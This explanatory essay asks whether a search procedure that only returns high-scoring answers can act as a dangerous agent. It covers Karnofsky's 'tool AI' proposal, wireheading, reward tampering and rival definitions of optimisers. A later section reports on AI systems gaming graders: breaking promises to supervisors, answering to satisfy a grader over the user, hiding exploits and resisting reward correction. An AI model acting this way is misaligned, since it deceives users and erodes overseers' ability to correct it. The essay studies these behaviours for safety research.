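# Whether a search procedure that only returns high-scoring answers can be dangerous as an agent

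## Background: search procedures, agents and the claim in dispute

A search procedure is a program that takes a set of options and a rule for scoring them, and returns an option with a high score. Navigation apps find routes this way, chess programs find moves, and airline software finds crew rosters. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety commonly use "agent" to mean a system that selects its outputs for their effects on its surroundings. Most of the literature on AI risk concerns agents. The worry is that a very capable agent with a badly chosen goal would pursue that goal even if people resisted.

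Since 2011 some writers have argued that this worry does not apply to search procedures. They say that a program that only returns the best-scoring option has no drive to bring anything about, so it lacks the dangers of an agent. The argument depends on words such as "goal", "try" and "maximise", which people use in several senses. The example of a route planner makes it easier to state the argument exactly.

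### The parts of a route planner

Suppose a driver asks a route planner for the quickest way to the airport. The candidates are a motorway, a ring road and a road through the town centre. The program uses distances, speed limits and current traffic to predict travel times of 42, 35 and 51 minutes respectively. It then scores each route using a function called the objective. Here the objective is the predicted time with a minus sign in front, so quicker routes score higher. The program compares the scores of −42, −35 and −51 and displays the ring road, which has the highest.

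Mathematics has separate names for two things the program has now found. If f is the objective and r stands for a route, then

max f(r) = −35

argmax f(r) = the ring road

The max is the highest score, and the argmax is the input that produces it. The driver wants the argmax rather than the max, which is −35. In everyday speech, people use "maximise" for finding either one, which causes confusion later in the debate.

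A program can score every candidate when there are only three routes, but a real road network contains far too many. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a research charity concerned with AI risk, pointed out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a designer would start from a standard method such as A* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend. Some faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. The term "search procedure", or "solver", therefore covers any program that takes an objective and a set of candidates and returns a high-scoring candidate, whether or not it finds the true argmax. An extremal answer is one that a solver picks because its score is at or near the top of the whole set.

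The predicted travel times come from the world model, the part of a system that predicts what would follow from an action or plan. The world model can be wrong when the objective is right, and vice versa. If the map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, the planner may recommend a bad route even though it scores routes by what the driver wants. It may also recommend a slow route despite perfect predictions if it scores routes by distance and the driver cares about time. Travel time is itself a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people care about, since the driver presumably also prefers not to pay heavy tolls or speed past a school.

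A route is a simple plan, a sequence of actions. Whatever carries it out is the executor. For a navigation app that is usually the driver, but a self-driving car could follow the same list of turns, and elsewhere the executor might be a script that runs whatever commands the solver returns. A planner that cannot act on its own can still have many executors. The essayist Gwern Branwen stresses in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the whole point of displaying directions is that countless drivers will act on them.

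An objective's horizon is how far into the future it counts consequences. The airport planner's objective counts minutes until arrival and nothing afterwards. A planner that scored a delivery firm's whole week would have a longer horizon, and it might return a slow route on Monday because that route leaves the van near the right depot on Tuesday. In a loop, someone or something calls the solver, executes its answer, observes the result and calls the solver again. Satellite navigation runs in a loop when the driver misses a turn and the device computes a new route from the new position.

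### Where the claim comes from

The argument developed in an exchange between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. As Karnofsky understood the institute's position, a machine far more intelligent than people would probably act to maximise a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome), and almost any such function would lead to disaster unless its designers took extraordinary care. In a May 2011 phone call, paraphrased in an edited record (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky suggested that if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after various actions, its designers could make it report the calculation instead of acting on it. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself would have to be safe, since a powerful system might, for instance, turn the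 planet into computing hardware to produce its answer.

Over the following weeks, Karnofsky made the proposal more concrete by email. He first sketched a two-line program that would predict the outcome of a hypothetical action and print the prediction. He then compared his proposed system to Google Maps. The user states a goal, the program returns instructions and shows where they lead, and the user can add constraints and ask again. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, and he thought connecting them was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

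On 18 May he wrote out the design in pseudocode, an informal notation for programs. In words, it runs as follows:

1. Construct an objective from what the user has asked for.
2. Take the first action on a fixed list and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score the predicted outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
4. Repeat for every action on the list, then report the leading one to the user, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

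The program has all the components of the route planner (candidates, objective, world model and search) and no executor. Karnofsky held that only the prediction function would have to exceed what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn picked the prediction function. Tallinn later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it, because a predictor good enough for the purpose would already amount to a general intelligence. He also asked whether it would be trivial to add a short "master" program that used the predictor repeatedly to maximise some explicit objective. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely".

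Most later writers cite the version in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique of the charity that he posted on the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that Google Maps scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. He argued that it "has no single parameter it is trying to maximize", and so has no reason to trick the user. He anticipated the reply that an observer can fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as to any set of actions. But he thought that a function fitted afterwards is not a quantity that drives the program's operations.

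He called such a program a tool and set it against an agent by writing an instruction list for each.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D | Calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to on the way, which other actions score well | Execute A |

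P serves as the objective, and D is the information the world model uses. The tool's and agent's lists share their first step, so a tool can in principle search as well as an agent does. Karnofsky distinguishes them only by what happens to the result. The tool's two instructions do not direct the program to make P large, either separately or together. He considered it a "category error" to describe such a program as "wanting" something, so he saw no reason to expect deception in its summary.

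The distinction is useful only if programmers can separate step 1 from step 2. Karnofsky believed that they can in nearly all modern software. His example was Watson, the IBM system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson spoke its answers on the programme, which is a kind of agent mode, but it could instead have displayed its leading candidates with their scores. He suspected that intelligence in general works this way, considering and scoring actions before executing any, though he said he was not highly confident of it. Some critics objected that a system must gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is already a kind of acting. He answered that a tool takes D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report that in its output and leave people to collect it.

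A wiki entry on LessWrong, *Tool AI* (2025), credits Karnofsky with coining the term, but others had already suggested machines that only answer questions. Karnofsky himself cited *Dreams of Friendliness*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, as the closest thing he had found to a public discussion of the idea. He also distinguished his tool from the "oracle" of earlier writing, which he read as either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful. The tool he described has no wishes. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of this part of the essay, gave a minimal example, an argmax function that takes a list of options with their values, finds the best option and returns its number in the list. The function takes no action, and the user decides what to do with the number.

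Karnofsky later put less weight on the distinction. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and explained it in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. One reason was that he had expected AI researchers to raise something like the tool argument against the institute's concerns, and he had not seen any do so. It also seemed to him that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, an effective agent may be much easier to build than an effective tool. He did not rule out the tool approach, but he thought the risk of its proving infeasible was greater than he had believed. His change of mind concerned what developers can and will build, and it left open whether a tool, once built, is safe for the reason he first gave.

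### The claim in four steps

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. A search procedure does not try to increase anything. It returns the candidate with the highest score and stops.
2. So it has no goals and is not an agent.
3. So its answers carry no danger beyond ordinary error.
4. So a system built around it is not dangerous as an agent either, however strong the search.

Karnofsky clearly held something close to the first two steps. He was more guarded about the third. In 2012 he allowed that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he denied that there was reason to expect intentional trickery as well. His conclusion was also weaker than the fourth step. He called a general intelligence in tool mode "far more safe" than one in agent mode, but he did not call it harmless. In the 2011 emails he had gone further and agreed with Tallinn that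 the program would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He was thinking of a user who asks it how to seize power. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

That concession is about misuse, in which a person uses the program to pursue a bad aim. In step 4, "dangerous as an agent" describes a system whose own selection of outputs pushes the world towards a result that nobody wanted, and keeps pushing when circumstances change or people get in the way. Someone can think misuse is a severe danger and still accept all four steps as a claim about this second danger.

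Each step adds a premise of its own and can fail even if the earlier steps hold, although the word "so" makes them look like a single chain of deduction. Step 1 is a claim about how a program works. Anyone who can read the code can check it for a route planner, but checking it is much harder for a large neural network, whose workings lie in billions of learned numbers. Step 2 adds a premise about what an agent is. A reader who defines agents by what they do to their surroundings, rather than by what they contain, could consistently accept step 1 and reject step 2. Joar Skalse's distinction between an optimiser that solves a problem and one that steers its surroundings is relevant here.

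Step 3 moves from the program to its answers. "Ordinary error" covers cases like the closed bridge missing from the map and the misread question. The step therefore rules out harm when the search has worked well and the answer really does have the top score. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply disputes this step in particular. Whether the step is true depends on the objectives and on the highest-scoring candidates, and a program's lack of goals does not obviously settle the matter either way.

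The last step draws a conclusion about the whole system from one of its parts. The system also includes the executor, and perhaps a loop and a world model that predicts how people will react to what they read on the screen. A whole can have properties that its parts lack. A thermometer and a heater wired together through a switch can keep a room at twenty degrees, though neither can do so alone. The phrase "however strong the search" extends the claim to much stronger searches. An arrangement that is harmless with today's route planner might behave differently with a solver that searches a vastly larger set of plans.

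Refuting an early step would not show that search procedures are dangerous. A program might contradict step 1 by containing a number that it works to increase, and still threaten nobody. Describing a thermostat as having a goal would contradict step 2, but it would not make the thermostat dangerous.

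## Finding the best input compared with raising a stored number

Step 1 of the argument is that a search procedure does not try to increase anything. One way to test this is to ask how a program would behave if it did try to increase its own score.

Suppose a programmer adds 1,000 to the score of each of the airport planner's routes. The max rises from −35 to 965, but the argmax is still the ring road. A program that worked to obtain a high max would have a reason to make this edit itself, and an even better reason to swap the objective for one that gives every route a million points, even though the scores would then no longer distinguish between routes. An ordinary planner makes neither edit, because it uses the scores only to compare routes.

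"Maximising a score" can therefore mean finding the input that scores highest, or acting to raise a number stored in a machine. The difference matters most when a system can change that number directly.

### Three programs for a delivery robot

A delivery robot has a register, a small piece of memory that normally records how many parcels it has delivered. This morning it can deliver its parcels, stay idle or overwrite the register. Its world model predicts these results:

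| Action | Parcels delivered | Register reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 10 | 10 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Overwrite | 0 | 1,000 |

For each action a, the world model predicts the number of parcels after the action, parcels(a), and the register's reading, register(a). Three programs could use these predictions.

- A bare argmax computes argmax parcels(a), returns the name of that action and stops.
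- A score-raiser computes argmax register(a) and executes the action.
- An outcome-ranker computes argmax parcels(a) and executes the action. It scores every predicted future with the objective it has now, even if its objective would be different in that future.

The bare argmax returns the word "deliver", and the robot stays where it is until someone acts on the answer. The score-raiser overwrites the register, because 1,000 is more than 10. The outcome-ranker delivers the parcels, because overwriting the register puts no parcels on doorsteps and so scores 0, the same as idling. The outcome-ranker would also turn down a chance to edit its objective so that standing still counted as a thousand parcels, because it evaluates the edit with its current objective, under which standing still scores 0.

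A designer could also build a bare argmax that scores actions by the register reading. It would return the word "overwrite" and do nothing more. That makes four combinations:

| | Returns the answer | Executes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective counts parcels | Bare argmax: displays "deliver" | Outcome-ranker: delivers |
| Objective is the register reading | Displays "overwrite" | Score-raiser: overwrites |

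What the objective measures and what happens to the answer are separate design choices.

Step 1 is true of the bare argmax that counts parcels, since no part of it works to make a stored number larger. But it is also true of the outcome-ranker, which passes up a reading of 1,000 for the sake of ten parcels. That robot drives around the streets and selects actions for their effects on its surroundings, so it is still an agent in the usual sense. Step 2 therefore does not follow from step 1, because something can lack a drive to raise an internal number and still be more than a tool.

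A defender could read step 1 more broadly, as the claim that a search procedure does not try to increase anything, including the number of parcels on doorsteps. Read this way, step 1 does distinguish the bare argmax from the outcome-ranker. But both programs perform the same calculation and differ only in the instruction to execute the result. Karnofsky had already made that distinction in his instruction lists for a tool and an agent. If "parameter" means a number inside the program, his remark that Google Maps has no single parameter it is trying to maximise doesn't add a second safeguard.

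The robot's list of actions includes "overwrite" only because the register is part of the world the robot acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats argmax as the simplest model of an agent that stands outside its environment, like a person playing a video game through a controller. Such an agent has a function from actions to rewards and picks the action with the highest reward. A real machine is physically part of its environment and can alter its own parts. The airport planner's candidates are all routes, so none of them involves overwriting a register.

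### Wireheading and the delusion box

Writers on AI call the score-raiser's behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the rats pressed the button so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

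According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would behave similarly. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that chooses actions for the reward it expects. Yudkowsky expected it to take control of its reward channel, and so to stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works the idea out for several kinds of agent. Each has a "delusion box", a device that can alter observations before they reach the agent. At every step the agent acts on the world and supplies a small program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

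For an agent that seeks reward, the calculation is short. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and it arrives as part of the observation. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having a working box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. A working box can supply a reward of 1, so using it is worth more than p. Leaving it alone is worth less than

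p × r + (1 − p) × 1

because the agent expects only r if the box exists, and can hope for at most 1 if it does not. Using the box is the better choice once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). With r at 0.5, the agent starts to falsify its reward when it is two-thirds sure that the box works, if not before.

Ring and Orseau reached similar conclusions about two other agents. The first has a goal that its designers defined by what the agent observes, so it can send itself the observations that indicate success. For example, a robot with the goal of seeing ten parcels on doorsteps could hold ten photographs up to its camera. The second tries to predict its inputs, and it uses the box to make them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box in the long run, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

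All four agents use the same argmax formula, which picks the action with the highest expected future utility. They differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh different future times. So knowing that a system uses argmax isn't enough to tell whether it will wirehead. That depends on whether its objective refers to its inputs or to the world beyond them.

An agent that has falsified its reward is not necessarily harmless. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program always gives itself a reward of 0, the reward-seeker's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to keep its original code, because it has to survive to go on collecting reward. These arguments are informal and concern idealised agents, which Ring and Orseau acknowledge by calling their results "statements" rather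 than theorems.

### Judging the future by the present objective

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey objected to reinforcement learning as a basis for very intelligent machines because the goal of collecting reward does not match human goals. He proposed instead an observation-utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a utility to each whole history of interaction and acts to bring about histories that score well. Like the outcome-ranker, it uses its current utility function to judge possible futures, including any in which someone has altered that function.

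An early reader objected that a physical version of this agent must contain one component that calculates values and another that picks the action with the highest value, so the picker would seem to be trying to raise a score it receives as reward from the calculator. Dewey answered that the agent would have no motive to alter the calculator. In the robot's case, the picker compares 10, 0 and 0, the values the calculator currently assigns to three futures. Anything a tampered calculator might later output is part of one of those futures, and it adds to that future's value only if the current objective rewards it.

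Dewey also pointed out a limit to his own definition. Any agent counts as an observation-utility maximiser if its utility function gives 1 to the history in which it acts as it actually does and 0 to every other history, and such a function can be written for any agent. Observers can't tell from the formula alone whether a system is evaluating outcomes, so Karnofsky was right to put little weight on utility functions fitted to a program afterwards.

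The people Karnofsky was arguing with had in mind an AI that ranks outcomes. The Singularity Institute's paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* is about a future AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". A note in the paper excludes agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, because they may wirehead and may never become superintelligent. Showing that a program does not try to raise an internal score therefore does not distinguish it from the kind of AI the paper is about.

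Everitt and colleagues put the difference between the two kinds of agent into a pair of formulas. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Θₜ be the settings of the reward function at that time. If it is now time k, an agent that maximises the reward it will receive chooses actions to make this sum large:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The sum runs over future times, and each state earns whatever the reward function gives at that time. The agent can raise the total by changing either the states or the settings. The alternative is to score all future states with the settings that hold now:

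Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The agent cannot change Θₖ, which is already fixed when it chooses. In this formula, later settings matter only by affecting later states.

That influence can still cause trouble, as a small grid world shows. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The reward function is corrected if the agent visits the user, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises received reward sets the reward for both objects to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

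An agent that judges by its current settings leaves the tiles alone. Its behavior toward the user depends on how it plans. If it foresees that new settings would lead it to act differently later, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though it would always follow its current settings, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

The rock-gathering agent tries to get rocks into the goal area, not to raise a stored number. This is part of why it resists correction, since a corrected reward function would lead to fewer rocks there. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. One assumption is that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might also change it to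 convince them that it will cooperate.

An agent that uses its present objective can still falsify the objective's input. A robot that counts parcels from camera images could still show its camera photographs of parcels. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. One remedy they examine is Bill Hibbard's proposal to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw observations. This requires a good world model. Hibbard remarks in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a poor model has simpler ways to fail. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and try to dry its hair.

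### Whether training on reward produces a score-raiser

In all these examples a designer writes the rule by which the system chooses, but developers of large language models don't write such a rule. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and the training program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The result is a policy, a learned way of responding to situations. The policy isn't necessarily trying to get reward, even though the training program selected it for getting reward.

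The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner rejected this inference in 2022, writing that "reward is not the optimization target". He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. Rewarding a robot each time it puts a parcel on a doorstep strengthens the computations that recognise doorsteps and carry parcels. It also strengthens a computation that aims at the reward signal if one already existed and helped, but it does not create one. Training that selects for reward selects equally for everything that reliably accompanied reward, such as parcels on doorsteps. Turner compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

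He limited the argument to common training methods and did not apply it to AIXI, which seeks reward by definition. He has since conceded that the argument has a weakness, because language models are trained on ordinary text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. He says he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still expects that ordinary training will not make it a model's main aim.

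Much of what people call reward hacking does not count against Turner's view. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to score well, but it may not have a high score as its goal. Turner's test is whether a model would reliably choose to get the reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, as the score-raiser would. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on tasks that invited progressively worse cheating, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model edited the function in well under 1% of trials.

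Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without representing reward, but their more recent evidence is less reassuring. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to tell from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

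Their method is to change what the model believes about its grader. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the measure is

R(grader prefers it, users do not) − R(users prefer it, grader does not)

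A positive gap means the model favors the grader's taste over the users'. The researchers convert the rates to log-odds for the main comparisons, so that rates close to 0 or 1 don't hide an effect. They set the grader against users because a model with information only about the grader's taste might treat it as the users' taste too, and adopt the style to please them. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time on short coding tasks.

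Højmark and colleagues then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions simply respond more to any preference they have read about.

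These results count against a confident claim that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to their graders. They do not meet Turner's test, because a model that broke its promise also completed the task, and nobody offered it a high score for doing nothing. The measure also does not distinguish models that value the grader's approval for itself from models that seek it for a further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they also differ from the models that companies release.

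For newer models, Højmark and colleagues draw on developers' and evaluators' reports. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that the representation was affecting that behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model may have done this to pass the task, so it is weaker evidence about motive.

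A model can behave this way without acting on the world. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected from the o3 run, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that a grader would reward an even one. The model answered to satisfy the grader rather than the user. Like Karnofsky's tool, it only displayed an answer on a screen. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool because its instructions contain no motive for it, but reinforcement learning can give a model a motive that nobody wrote into its instructions.

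## What makes something an optimiser: solving a problem or steering its surroundings

Step 2 of the argument is that a search procedure is not an agent because it does not try to increase anything. Whether this follows depends on what an agent is. Writers on AI safety have proposed several definitions, which differ even on whether thermostats and chess programs qualify. Most define "optimiser" rather than "agent", and people use "optimiser" both for a program that solves a maximisation problem and for a person who is good at getting what they want.

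### One word for two things

In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse gave the two meanings separate names. An optimizer_1 solves a computational optimisation problem. An optimizer_2 acts in ways that reliably push its environment in a certain direction, as people do.

His example of an optimizer_1 that is not an optimizer_2 is a linear-program solver, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear function within linear limits. A furniture maker might use one to decide how many tables and chairs to build from a stock of timber, and it might return 12 tables and 8 chairs. If someone connected those two numbers to the wheels of a robot in a maze, the robot would move. But there would be no reason to expect it to head for the exit unless that person had written the linear program so that its solutions were good moves.

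Skalse's opposite case is a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table with an entry for each pair of situation and action, and adjusts the entries as rewards arrive. After enough practice it heads for the exit from wherever it starts, so it is an optimizer_2. Skalse held that it is not an optimizer_1 because it runs no optimisation algorithm internally. A minor objection is that many such learners pick the action with the highest entry for the current situation, which is an argmax over a few candidates, but they never look ahead or compare plans. Skalse drew the distinction because some arguments about tool AI, including one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, seemed to him to shift from the first sense to the second.

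Abram Demski had made a similar distinction earlier that year in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can construct any candidate, evaluate it and then try another, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't undo its flight after missing the target, and each turn it makes affects which turns remain possible.

A controller can use selection to choose its actions. During a game, a chess program is a controller, because it cannot take back its moves. But it selects each move by trying out many continuations in its model of the game. It is a good selector if it finds moves that score highly in the model, but it has to win to do well as a controller. Demski thought the best known way to build a powerful controller was to put search inside it.

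He did not find an exact boundary between selection and control. He considered whether controllers have to do well at every moment while selection processes only need a good final result, but evolution by natural selection didn't fit, because he regarded it as selection even though it happens in real time. He came to suspect that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

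### Definitions by mechanism and by behaviour

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which Skalse also co-wrote, uses a narrower definition. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Its behaviour is irrelevant under this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. Planning algorithms qualify, and so do the learning algorithms that adjust a neural network during training.

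By this definition, Karnofsky's tool and the airport planner are both optimisers, whether or not anyone acts on their answers. Hubinger and colleagues chose the definition because they were worried about systems that push consistently towards an unsafe objective, and they assumed that search makes such consistency likely. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this consistency. Commenting on Skalse's post, Evan Hubinger said that he reserves "agent" for an optimiser that searches over what its own action should be. That would make the delivery robot's outcome-ranker an agent, but not the airport planner, which searches over turns for somebody else to make.

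Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system by what it tends to do, regardless of its internal structure. It is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves an estimate in the direction that lowers a function fastest. The function is (x² − 2)², which is lowest when x is √2, and each step replaces x with

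x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the next estimate is 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next one is 2.916, and later estimates fall back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Estimates outside the basin don't return to 1.414. An estimate of −1 leads to −√2, and an estimate of 30 jumps to about −78 and then further and further away.

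A team building a house is also an optimising system, because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not, since nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap also fails this test, because water that gets out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A tree passes because it grows back after losing a branch, but it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Flint therefore drops the word "optimiser" and speaks only of optimising systems. Some systems can be divided this way, such as a robot that moves a vase. A tiny change to the robot's memory can make it take the vase somewhere else, and Flint suggests that changes of this sort may point to something like an agent.

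Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Flint leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if the firm learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

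They illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It goes in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse goes the way it chooses only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. A clockwork toy that always turns right would have matched the mouse on the old ice, but it would carry on turning right on the new ice.

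In the formal version, the experimenter also cuts the link between the choice and everything it affects. If the mouse's choice no longer moves the mouse, the location of the cheese should stop influencing the choice. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments correctly identify the decisions in a system and the quantities those decisions serve. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out what the agent ultimately values, the procedure will label some earlier cause of it as the goal.

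Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what is included in the system. A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. One commenter on Kenton's LessWrong summary of *Discovering Agents* replied that most readers think of agents as physical things, and that it is odd to call an object combined with the history of its design an agent.

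LessWrong's *Optimization*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky last edited on 28 May 2026, describes optimisation as a viewpoint that people take on a process when they can easily predict features of the outcome by supposing that something forced it towards a target. The December 2024 version instead described a kind of process, one that systematically finds better solutions than before. The main example in the new version is the chess program Stockfish, because a human opponent can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win. By contrast, following the slope step by step shows which pit a ball rolling down a rugged mountain will get stuck in, while supposing that the ball aims for the bottom gives the wrong answer. The new version still mentions a search for actions that hit improbable targets, so the viewpoint supplements the older idea rather than replacing it.

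### Five systems compared

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. For "A or B, and not A", it returns A false and B true. Normally the formula describes a self-contained problem such as a puzzle. One commenter on Skalse's post imagined encoding the dynamics of the world instead. Some variables would then represent actions ("the robot turns left at 9:01") and others events ("the parcel is on the doorstep at 9:30"). The formula would describe what leads to what, and a final clause would require the parcel to arrive. Any solution the same solver found would then contain a plan for delivering the parcel.

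The table applies each definition to both uses of the solver and to three other systems. The thermostat is a finished device attached to a heater, and a person plays each move the chess engine returns. Skalse, Demski and the others classified some of these cases, and the other entries follow from their definitions.

| Definition | Satisfiability solver on a puzzle | Thermostat | Chess engine, one call per move | Gradient descent finding √2 | Satisfiability solver with the world's dynamics |
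|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse's optimizer_1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skalse's optimizer_2 | No | Yes | Yes, over a whole game | No | Only if something executes its plans |
| Demski's selection and control | Selection | Control | Control with selection inside | Selection | Selection, with control around it if something executes its plans |
| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
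| Optimising system (Flint) | In memory, for some algorithms | Yes, with the heater and room | Yes, with the player and board | Yes, in memory | In memory; in the world only if it can correct for disturbances |
| Agent (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No, without its designers | Only if it can learn of the change | No | Only if it can learn of the change |
| Viewpoint (LessWrong) | Yes, for the printed answer | Barely | Yes | Barely | Yes, for where the plan leads |

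The internal-search definition and optimizer_1 classify all five systems the same way, because both depend only on the algorithm, not on what happens to its output. They include gradient descent and exclude the thermostat. Optimizer_2 includes the thermostat and excludes gradient descent, because the thermostat changes a room while the square-root program changes only a number.

Flint's definition covers both solving a problem and steering the surroundings, because it allows the target to be a state of the computer's own memory. Skalse requires an effect on the environment. Flint's test is whether a system reaches a narrow set of target states from many starting points and despite disturbances. A satisfiability solver may or may not pass, depending on how it works. One that starts with a guess and flips values until everything fits will recover if someone overwrites the guess, but one that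 rules out possibilities in order might miss the answer if someone alters its record of what it has ruled out. When the target states lie outside the machine, the behaviour Flint describes can be called steering.

The thermostat steers the room's temperature, but Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. Flint's definition requires a system to recover from changes in the state of the room. The thermostat does this when someone opens a window, because it turns on the heater once the temperature drops. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition requires a system to adapt when its own actions start to have different effects. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat turns on the cooler when the room gets cold, which makes the room colder.

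The chess engine's case depends on how it learns about a change. If a tournament lets knights move in a new way and nobody edits the engine's rules, the engine plays on as before, like the thermostat. If somebody does edit them, it finds different moves at once, with no change to its search. Kenton and colleagues count only changes that the system can become aware of, as the mouse does through repeated trials. It is debatable whether editing the rules informs the engine or builds a new one. If it builds a new one, the adaptation belongs to the engine together with its programmers.

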